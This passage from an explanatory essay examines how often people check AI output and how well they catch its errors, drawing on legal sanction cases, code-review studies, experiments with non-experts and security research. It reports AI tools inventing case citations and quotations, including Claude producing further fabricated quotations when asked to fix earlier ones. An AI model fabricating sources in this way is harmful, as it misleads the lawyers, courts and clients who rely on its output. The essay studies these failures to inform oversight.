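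Pfefferkorn also found that, of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. She describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so their share of the errors partly reflects how common they are. But a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read the brief, and Pfefferkorn cites heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff as reasons some lawyers don't check.

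### A lawyer who knew about the errors

Ignorance of hallucination can't explain every failure to check. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) quotes a federal court order from Louisiana about a lawyer who had used Claude to write a brief in a personal injury case. He gave the draft to a law clerk, who found invented quotations. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, but it invented more, and he filed the new version without reviewing it.

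Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. He praised the lawyer's candour but found it "difficult to fathom" how someone who knew the risks could have trusted Claude to fix the brief.

The first check worked because the clerk read the draft and recognised the errors. The lawyer then mistakenly treated the corrected version as if that check still covered it. In the residual-error formula, an AI correction is a new output with its own chance of being wrong. Developers face the same problem with coding agents, which may revise a program many times after the developer reviews it.

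Experience helped the radiologists in the mammography experiment to recognise wrong advice, but it doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check AI output. National Law Review's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a solo practitioner with forty years' experience who was rushing to draft a motion over a weekend. He asked Microsoft Copilot for supporting cases and filed them without checking that they existed. At one of the largest firms in the United States, a lawyer lost a motion after citing authorities that didn't support her claims. Her request for reconsideration contained even more hallucinated citations.

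A second reader may not check either. The Straits Times reports that lawyers on both sides of a civil case in Mississippi submitted AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock fined four of them a total of $8,000. Local counsel represent an out-of-town colleague's client in the local court, and she wrote that the case showed the risk of serving as a "rubberstamp" in that role.

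### A company that doubled its output

Software companies record who reviewed each change, so researchers can measure the checking rate more directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and measured progress in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the product.

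The developers didn't reach the target until the tenth month. The company's total pull requests tripled, partly because it had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Measure | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
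| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with written comments. The percentages also understate the increase in code merged without a colleague's review, because the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages refer to the same two periods, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

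Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-authored and other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to receive a human review, and after June 2025 they received about 9% more human comments. That suggests that people reviewed a smaller share of the changes because there were so many, although the company decided which changes to label as AI-authored and may have done so unevenly. Late in the study, the company also chose to let AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

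These figures are only a rough guide to the checking rate. A developer may have read the AI's code carefully before proposing it, even if no colleague did. A reviewer who approved it without comment may have read it closely for half an hour or only glanced at the title.

The company used AI with unusual enthusiasm and set no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools. He and colleagues regard the productivity gain as an upper bound for the industry. It is harder to say whether the decline in human review is also unusually large, because a company with less money for AI might generate less code but also employ fewer reviewers.

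### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one broke something. Even as human review declined, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if less review had let through many changes that visibly broke the product, developers would have reverted many of them.

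The revert rate is much weaker evidence about silent errors. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change, so a missing permission check doesn't affect the rate until it causes trouble. With fewer people reading the code, the rate could even fall because more faults go unnoticed.

Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after developers merged an AI-authored change, they were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. But the researchers call this result only suggestive because they had no data on which files each change touched.

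The total number of errors can also grow while the error rate stays stable or falls. Reverts per developer rose 40%, but pull requests grew faster, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests.

Another possibility is that human review never caught many errors, so losing some of it made little difference. The effect of the fall in human review from 89% to 68% depends heavily on what share of errors reviewers catch. If they found 80% of the errors in the changes they looked at, the share of errors left would rise from 29% to 46%. If they found 30%, it would rise only from 73% to 80%, which might not show up in the revert rate. AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. The study can't separate these explanations, because the company didn't randomly assign changes to human or automated review.

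### Conflicting results from open-source projects

Studies of public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub disagree about whether developers check AI-written code less. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests it examined that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter, reports a much higher rate of review. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently developers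 who run many agents, but their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those without AI, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of reduced attention.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. This may be because reviewers paid closer attention or because the code had more problems.

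Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that checking had increased. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen nearly to the level for human-written ones, about 14%. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more projects now require a review but each reviewer puts less into it.

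Much of the disagreement comes from who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

The number of remaining errors depends more on whether the developer reads an agent's code before merging it than on what we call the developer. A developer who reads the code is checking it, and knows better than a colleague what the request was. But if the request was mistaken, the same developer is likely to overlook the mistake again, and nobody else has a chance to notice it.

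To find out why the results conflict, Agarwal and colleagues studied what practitioners write about code review. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to select and label a sample of 3,100, and then built a theory from the labels, mostly by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Their central claim is that whether AI makes software better or worse depends on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review.

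That would explain why different projects show opposite trends, but the theory is based on opinions, and the researchers present it as something to test. They warn that the posts over-represent enthusiastic early adopters and companies selling AI tools, and that AI may have written some of the posts. The posts are good evidence of what developers argue about, such as whether human review is still necessary, but not of how many developers review AI-written code.

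### The time that checking takes

One reason to skip checks is that they slow down work that AI was supposed to speed up. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developer. That time includes waiting as well as reading, and the reviewers were also handling about twice as many pull requests each.

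In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but the tools have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest. A study by He and colleagues covered later tools, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. By their more conservative estimate, developers were producing 1.46 times as many pull requests by April 2026 as they would have without AI.

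The two results conflict less than they seem to. METR's developers worked on mature projects, and He and colleagues found that starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how long a proper check takes. A company can merge more changes by reviewing faster or by reviewing less, and He and colleagues conclude that this company kept pace by letting work bypass human reviewers.

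### Why people may miss rare errors

People have good reason to check less as a tool improves. In the earlier example, where 5% of outputs were wrong, a $3 check was worthwhile if an undetected error would cost more than $75. When only 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to $375. A developer who stops checking code changes where an undetected error would cost less than that is acting sensibly, provided her estimates are right.

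Parasuraman and Manzey reported complacency in people monitoring reliable machines, and it could make professionals check less than the calculations justify. In the study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers approved more and commented less over time, which may also reflect complacency. But they may instead have learned which changes were safe to approve, and the drop in comments is consistent with either explanation.

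When errors are rare, people who do check can also miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures of objects for a tool, much as airport screeners search luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This seems to happen partly because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

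It is uncertain how far this applies to text or code. The volunteers were looking only for a tool and usually found nothing, while a code reviewer also comments on naming, design and style, which may keep her attentive. She can also run tests, which don't become less reliable after 99 sound changes. But someone skimming a hundred citations that all turn out to be real is in much the same position as the volunteers.

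The medical studies in the previous section loosely fit the idea, because experts tended to do worse with wrong advice in the studies where the AI was wrong less often, but the studies differed in almost every other way. A more accurate AI also tends to fail on harder cases, so its errors would be difficult to catch even if they were common. Separating the two effects would require showing reviewers the same errors at different frequencies.

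### More errors left by a better tool

In the first hypothetical example, a skilled user checked 90% of 1,000 outputs and left 14 of the 50 errors. Suppose she switches to a tool that is wrong only 1% of the time but produces 5,000 outputs over the same period. There are still 50 errors. If she still finds 80% of the errors in the outputs she checks, but now checks only 40% of them, the number left is

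**5,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 34**

With the better tool, more than twice as many errors remain, even though she does more checking than before. At three minutes per check, her 2,000 checks take 100 hours instead of 45. She finds 16 errors, so she spends more than six hours checking for each one, compared with 75 minutes before. To reduce the remaining errors to 14 again, she would have to spend 225 hours checking 4,500 outputs.

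If rare errors were also harder to notice, she would miss somewhat more of them. In the picture experiment, the share of tools that people found fell from 93% to 70%. A similar proportional drop would lower her detection rate from 0.8 to about 0.6 and leave 38 errors.

Each output is still safer than before, since the share that is wrong after review fell from 1.4% with the old tool to 0.68% with the new one. A client who receives a single document benefits from the change, but the firm that has to answer for all 5,000 may see more complaints. Supporters and critics of human review can both be right if one group is thinking about the chance of an error in any one output and the other about the total number of errors.

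The numbers are invented, and the result depends on volume growing as fast as accuracy improves. If the user asked the better tool for only 1,000 outputs and checked 40% of them, about 7 errors would remain, half as many as when the user checked the old tool's outputs far more carefully.

### Rules that require someone to check

Courts have responded to false citations by insisting that lawyers check their sources fully. In the Louisiana case, Judge Edwards wrote that Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal courts, requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer in February to pay $2,500 for using AI to draft most or all of a brief, not verifying it, and not being forthcoming when the court asked about it.

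The same court had considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked any AI-generated text for accuracy. It decided against the rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). UNC Law Library mentions new rules in other courts that require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers in one case from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

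A certificate might lead lawyers to check more often by reminding them when they file, or they might sign it without checking. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers will certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file false citations anyway. Some courts require lawyers to label AI-generated text so that judges know which briefs to double-check. The legal journalist Joe Patrice told KIOS that these labels will soon be useless, because every brief will carry one once AI is part of nearly all legal software.

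The penalties give lawyers a fairly weak incentive to check citations. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of over $110,000. These amounts include fee awards as well as fines, and they apply only to lawyers whose errors someone noticed. Still, looking up a citation takes so little time that even a small chance of a $3,000 penalty should justify it. Many lawyers don't do it, which suggests that they trust the output or are too rushed to weigh the risk, and a higher fine wouldn't necessarily change either.

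Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the reviewer's attention more directly. It covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine. Once these duties apply, providers will have to supply such systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias.

Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan scored much lower when the advice they received contained planted errors, despite their training in AI. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, and generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't set the share of outputs a person has to check.

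## Whether people can spot errors in work they could not do themselves

The doctors and developers in the previous sections mostly reviewed work they could have done without AI, but many people now use AI for work they couldn't do themselves. A sales manager who has never written a program can upload a spreadsheet, ask for a forecast and receive a statistical model with an explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, report that 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals used tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly to analyse data.

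### Business users judging a data analysis

In the first of two surveys, Virk and Liu showed 10 professionals eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictitious television company. All 10 participants had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. For each task, the AI had written and run code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had checked against the code. They had to notice when an analysis was a poor way to answer the question, and were not tested on spotting invented functions or ordinary bugs.

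The conditions favoured careful review. Each task came with a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, participants didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain these misses. When the AI analysed why sales peaked on certain dates, it ignored holidays, and most participants didn't object, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.

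Everyone missed another flaw, though this one is more debatable. The AI had to find the conditions that would maximise sales, but it considered only values already in the data. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had. Virk and Liu count this as a failure of critical thinking, but a statistician might defend the AI's choice, because the data can't show what happens at spending levels the company never tried.

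Participants found some valid flaws, 72% of which involved technical content. For example, the AI compared two models for predicting sales and preferred the one with the lower "mean squared error", about 134 million. A chief marketing officer complained that nothing backed up the results and that "we're just supposed to trust" them. That was a good objection, because the error figure shows which model predicted better but not whether either was good enough to use. Its square root, about 11,600, would have been more helpful, since a manager could compare it with a normal week's sales. A marketing associate who read the same analysis saw no obvious deficiencies.

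Some participants also criticised sound choices. One wanted to use more of the data to test a model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A user who acted on that objection would probably have made the analysis worse.

### A question about a range, an answer about one price

One task was to find how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000.

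Suppose average sales are $500,000 a week and the model predicts $520,000 at a price of $1,000. The AI then reports a possible gain of $20,000. If the same model would have predicted $560,000 at $900, the right answer is $60,000, and a manager who relies on the AI sets the wrong price. A reader can notice this mistake without knowing statistics, just by seeing that the question was about a range of prices and the answer is about one.

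Five of the ten participants noticed. In the second survey, 18 new participants reviewed new analyses that the researchers had divided into separate steps. For half of the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each step, such as a different type of model. Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis with steps alone found the flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

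Virk and Liu suggest that technical alternatives can overwhelm readers when the actual flaw is simple. That is plausible, but each group had only nine people, so the difference could be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.13). On four other tasks, participants found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. The steps alone substantially improved detection only for the pricing flaw.

The surveys have limits besides their size. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, is much weaker than current ones, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of today's tools. The results may still apply to how people review an analysis, although a stronger model's mistakes could be harder to spot. People at work know their own data and can ask follow-up questions, which should help them, but they seldom get a warning with every answer or a bonus for finding mistakes. Most importantly, Virk and Liu didn't give the same analyses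 to professional data analysts, so we don't know how many of the flaws an expert would have found.

### Confidence in a plausible answer

Data analysis is unusual because a layperson can follow some of the steps. When people ask a factual question outside their knowledge, they often have only the answer and its explanation to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 American participants could judge such answers. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, an older Google model, gave to multiple-choice exam questions, and others judged GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each was right.

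The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a participant would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59 to 60% with the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see, scored 75 to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

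Participants also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants then gave their own answers. From the published averages, we estimate that participants changed about 180 of every 1,000 AI answers, about half of which were wrong. Of the answers they changed, roughly 110 had been wrong and 70 had been right, and they corrected 59 of the wrong ones. They therefore rejected about 22% of the AI's errors but corrected only 12%, and they also rejected 14% of its right answers. Their final accuracy was slightly lower than the AI's own, at 51% compared with 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% compared with 47% for PaLM 2.

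These questions were harder than most everyday ones because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were uncertain. They also told the trivia group not to look anything up, so participants could not simply check whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge answers just by reading them. Many people use chatbots this way, although they are free to look things up.

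In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated answers to medical questions without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They found low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants were also willing to act on the advice. Fluent writing may have raised the scores, and rating an answer in a study is different from following it when ill. Still, the ratings suggest that patients can't rely on their own impression of an answer to spot bad advice.

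### Programmers without security training

A programmer can also be a non-expert if the task requires knowledge of security. The best-known experiment on this is now mainly of historical interest because it used Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of them also had an AI assistant.

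One task was to write a function that opens files but refuses access to any file outside the folder `/safedir`. One participant asked the assistant for this and accepted code that checked only whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. Both of these paths pass that check:

```
/safedir/notes.txt
/safedir/../payroll.txt
```

In a file path, `..` means "go up one folder", so a path containing it can lead to a payroll file outside the permitted folder. A function that misses this can still open ordinary files and refuse an obvious violation such as `/payroll.txt`, so a user who tries both will think it works. Only 12% of the participants with the AI assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it.

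Participants who had the assistant wrote less secure code than those without it on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. On the folder task, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those with secure solutions. Only about four people were in the secure group. One participant who was weak in JavaScript said, "I trusted the machine to know more than I did".

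Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that people with the AI assistant produced "significantly less secure code". Some individual tasks showed significant differences, but when the researchers combined all five tasks and controlled for experience, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several later experiments, which gave mixed results. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences in security among 58 people working on one programming task in C. According to *GenSIaC* (2025), the participants were computer science students, and those with AI wrote code that worked better, with a rate of security bugs at most 10% higher. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, improved security on the harder of two problems. Serafini and colleagues rigged ChatGPT to recommend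 MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data, and found that warnings didn't overcome people's reliance on it.

Paying for a better AI tool may not make developers' code more secure. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports on a study of 159 freelance developers, in which some were given the free version of Google's Gemini and others the paid version. There was no significant difference in security between the code from these two groups.

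In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote fully secure code on either of two tasks, with or without Copilot, yet most were confident that they had. One task involved OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account on another service without their password. Only five people without Copilot and two with it recognised that their OAuth code was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments.

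People were just as mistaken about code they had written themselves, which weakens the claim that AI causes false confidence. It also supports the idea that missing knowledge affects both writing and reviewing. A programmer who doesn't know that a protection is necessary will leave it out and won't notice when an AI does the same.

### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

People can know that AI output is unreliable without being able to find the errors in it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise vibe coding, making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result mainly by running it. It compared non-developers, novice developers and professionals, with 54 people in each group.

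Non-developers, novices and professionals had similar opinions of AI-written code. When asked whether such code looks correct but hides deeper problems, non-developers gave a median answer of 4 on a five-point scale, where 5 means strong agreement. The median was 3 for novices and 3.5 for professionals, and the differences weren't significant. Answers to the other five questions about code quality didn't differ significantly either.

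Their reported behaviour differed, but less than the researchers' phrase "perception–action gap" might suggest:

| Reported practice (median, 1 to 5) | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests or reviews it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trusts it without fully understanding it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Asks the AI again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
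| Sometimes gives up on debugging because the code is too hard to understand | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only the last two rows show significant differences. When asked separately how often they checked code before using it, about 45% of professionals answered "always". The only people who answered "never" were non-developers.

The survey therefore suggests that experience matters most after something has gone wrong. Non-developers may test a program as conscientiously as professionals, but when a test fails, they can often do little except ask the AI to try again. Fawzy and colleagues also found that group membership no longer predicted these behaviours after accounting for how much people used AI and how much they coded without it. People who coded more without AI reported checking more often. This fits the idea that practice builds the ability to check, though people who enjoy careful work may also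 write more code by hand.

These answers are self-reports, and people may mean different things by "carefully". A non-developer who clicks every button and a professional who writes 30 tests could both choose 4. The survey also didn't measure whether anyone found an error. The grouping by experience is somewhat uncertain too, since 25 of 96 people described their experience differently when asked again four weeks later.

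People can know that AI makes mistakes without doubting a particular result. For example, someone may believe that AI code often has hidden problems and still think an AI-coded booking page is fine because everything they tried on it worked. A warning label about mistakes adds little if the user already agrees with it and doesn't know where to look for them.

### When the software reaches other people

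The consequences are clearest in apps that store other people's data. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a founder without a technical background who announced in March 2025 that AI had written all the code for Enrichlead, his paid online service. Within two days, strangers had bypassed the payment page and abused secret keys that the website exposed. He shut the service down soon after.

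In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found a similar flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose creator said he hadn't written a line of its code. The database lacked rules about which records each user could read, which exposed 1.5 million access tokens and about 4.75 million records. The site had worked for its users until then. Michels and colleagues chose such cases as illustrations, so the cases show that these failures happen but not how often.

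Broader counts suggest that security flaws are common in vibe-coded apps. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly available ones it examined. It rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical, and many involved access control. Many apps written by professionals also have vulnerabilities, so the 91.0% is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for those apps.

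In *SWE-chat* (2026), an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded changes, 0.15 in changes that people and AI had worked on together, and 0.12 in changes that people had written without AI. This suggests that human involvement makes a large difference, but people may also have used vibe coding for different kinds of software. The comparison doesn't separate experts from non-experts, since professionals vibe code too.

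### What non-experts catch and what they miss

These studies suggest a rough division. The examples in the table come from them, except for the button and the wrong founding year.

| Kind of error | Example | Do non-experts notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible malfunction | A button does nothing | Usually, if they use that part |
| Contradiction | The question is about a price range, but the answer covers one price | Often, especially if the steps are clear |
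| Conflict with what they know | A summary gives the wrong founding year for the reader's own company | Often, if the output states it plainly |
| Omission | An analysis of sales peaks ignores holidays | Seldom, even if they know the missing fact |
| Wrong method | An analysis of growth over several weeks compares advertising only with sales in the same week | Inconsistently |
| Security hole | A path containing `..` leads out of the permitted folder | Seldom, because normal use doesn't reveal it |

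Some of the evidence on the errors that are easier to spot comes from what people remember. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, about two-thirds of chatbot users said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of these identified them mainly by the poor quality of the content. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense". But people can report only the hallucinations they noticed. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had ever encountered one, and "not sure" may be the more accurate answer for many of the others too.

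Omissions are hard to spot, even for people with the relevant knowledge, because nothing in the output points to what is missing. In Virk and Liu's first survey, participants flagged wrong steps more often than missing ones.

A partly correct explanation can also keep readers from noticing that a method is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In six cases, the feedback explained when to use two measures of how closely variables move together but didn't mention that one of them, Spearman's coefficient, also suits ranked data such as satisfaction ratings. A student could therefore choose the wrong measure for a customer survey even if everything she read was true. The researchers expected students to notice errors such as a mistranslated word but to miss flaws in convincing explanations like this one, though they didn't test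 this on students.

### Whether judging takes the skill of doing

People can sometimes spot errors in work they couldn't do themselves. In the case of the pricing flaw, once the steps were easy to follow, eight of nine people who couldn't have built the model saw that it didn't answer the question. This is a counterexample to the argument from missing skill, which assumes that judging work takes the same skill as doing it.

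But the premise is also too optimistic, because people who have the necessary skill don't always use it. The marketers knew about holidays but didn't notice they were missing. Virk and Liu conclude that people struggle to apply what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. Limited interest may be part of the reason, since some participants wanted a summary with recommendations instead of a description of methods. Either way, teaching these users statistics wouldn't necessarily have helped them notice the missing holidays.

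The premise that people can't spot errors in work they couldn't do themselves holds up much better for security holes. A reviewer may need only one fact to spot the flaw, and someone who knows what `..` means could reject the folder function without being able to write a better one. But someone who lacks that fact won't know to look it up. Programmers who can write the function securely have usually learned about the danger, so in practice the people who can spot the flaw are mostly those who could have avoided it.

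Most beginners can't realistically check AI-written code by reading it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) cites a study in which first-year programming students succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood such code. People with no training would presumably do worse. They can ask the AI to explain the code, but if the explanation leaves out the same danger as the code, they won't learn of it.

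The size of the gap between experts and non-experts is uncertain, because none of these studies gave both groups the same faulty output. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists handled wrong suggestions much worse than very experienced ones, but both groups were trained doctors. Lay participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues corrected about 12% of the AI's wrong answers, while the dermatology physicians ended up right in about a third of the cases where their AI was wrong. The questions and AI systems were different, so this comparison shows only that a large gap is plausible.

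### When a weak check is good enough

Many non-experts use AI for things where a missed error does little harm. In the survey of vibe coders, 65% of non-developers used it for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work. The median non-developer strongly agreed that vibe coding let them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. If someone makes an app to sort her recipes and it occasionally files a soup under desserts, she can fix the error or live with it, and hiring a professional to review the app wouldn't be worth the money.

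Even a user who catches no errors at all benefits on average if

**(1 − p) × B > p × L**

where B is the benefit of a right output, and p and L are again the chance of an error and the loss it causes. If 10% of outputs are wrong and a right one saves $20 worth of time, using the tool is worthwhile as long as an average error costs less than $180. Users who catch some errors can afford a higher loss.

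This calculation assumes that the person who gets the benefit also bears the loss. It fails for Moltbook, whose users lost control of their data because of a flaw in someone else's software. It also assumes that the user notices when the stakes change. The owner of a hobby project that gradually becomes a business may add customer accounts without realising that she now needs access rules. In the survey, 17% of non-developers already used vibe coding for production software at work.

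Most projects probably never cause that kind of harm. In May 2026, the security company RedAccess reported finding sensitive company data in about 5,000 (1.3%) of about 380,000 publicly accessible sites and files made with four popular app-building services. That is far lower than the share of apps with vulnerabilities, partly because a flaw does no damage if the app holds nothing worth stealing. The scan may have missed other kinds of harm, such as exposed personal data.

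Other users face high stakes but have nobody else to ask. People who represent themselves in court account for more of the American entries in Charlotin's database than lawyers do, but the database doesn't count the people AI helped to find a valid argument or meet a deadline. If someone can't afford a lawyer, their AI-assisted brief should be compared with the one they would have written alone, which might also have contained serious mistakes.

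The same reasoning applies to medical advice, except when a confident wrong answer stops someone from seeking care they would have sought without advice. A person who lives hours from a clinic may be better off with a chatbot that is usually right than with no advice, even if they can't tell which answers are wrong. But someone with chest pain who would otherwise have called an ambulance is worse off if the chatbot wrongly convinces them it is indigestion.

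## What helps a reviewer find errors

A reviewer can miss an error because she didn't look closely at the output, or because she lacked a fact she needed to recognise the error. A warning can show her where to look. Explanations, checklists and tests can also supply the missing fact, but only if whoever wrote them knew it.

### Warnings and confidence signals

After their first trial with physicians in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a way to reduce automation bias and reported the results in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which each physician could consult or ignore. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the recommendations.

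One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on a benchmark, and a confidence signal for each case, shown as a numeric accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The signal was the average from three models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group that saw the reminder and the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

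In the earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may recover about half of the loss. But this estimate compares two trials with different models and physicians, and the interval for the cues' effect includes values too small to matter much. The trial of the cues tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so either could account for the benefit.

The result is an average over all the cases, so it doesn't tell us what physicians did when the light was green for a wrong recommendation. In the residual-error formula, a two-colour signal splits the detection rate in two:

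**d = f × r + (1 − f) × g**

When a red or green light marks each error, the share of errors a reviewer finds depends on how many are marked red and on the detection rate for each color. Suppose a physician finds 40% of errors without the lights, 80% of those marked red and 20% of those marked green (invented figures). The lights then help her find more errors overall if more than a third of the errors are marked red. But she finds only half as many of the errors marked green as she would have found without the lights.

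Tests with planted errors may make such a signal look more reliable than it is. Three models can probably recognise a mistake that a researcher planted, but they are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives the usual correlation for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

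If three equally good raters made independent errors, averaging their ratings would shrink the typical error by 42%. With a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, it would shrink by only about 8%. Forecasting differs from diagnosis, so the correlation for medical ratings could be lower.

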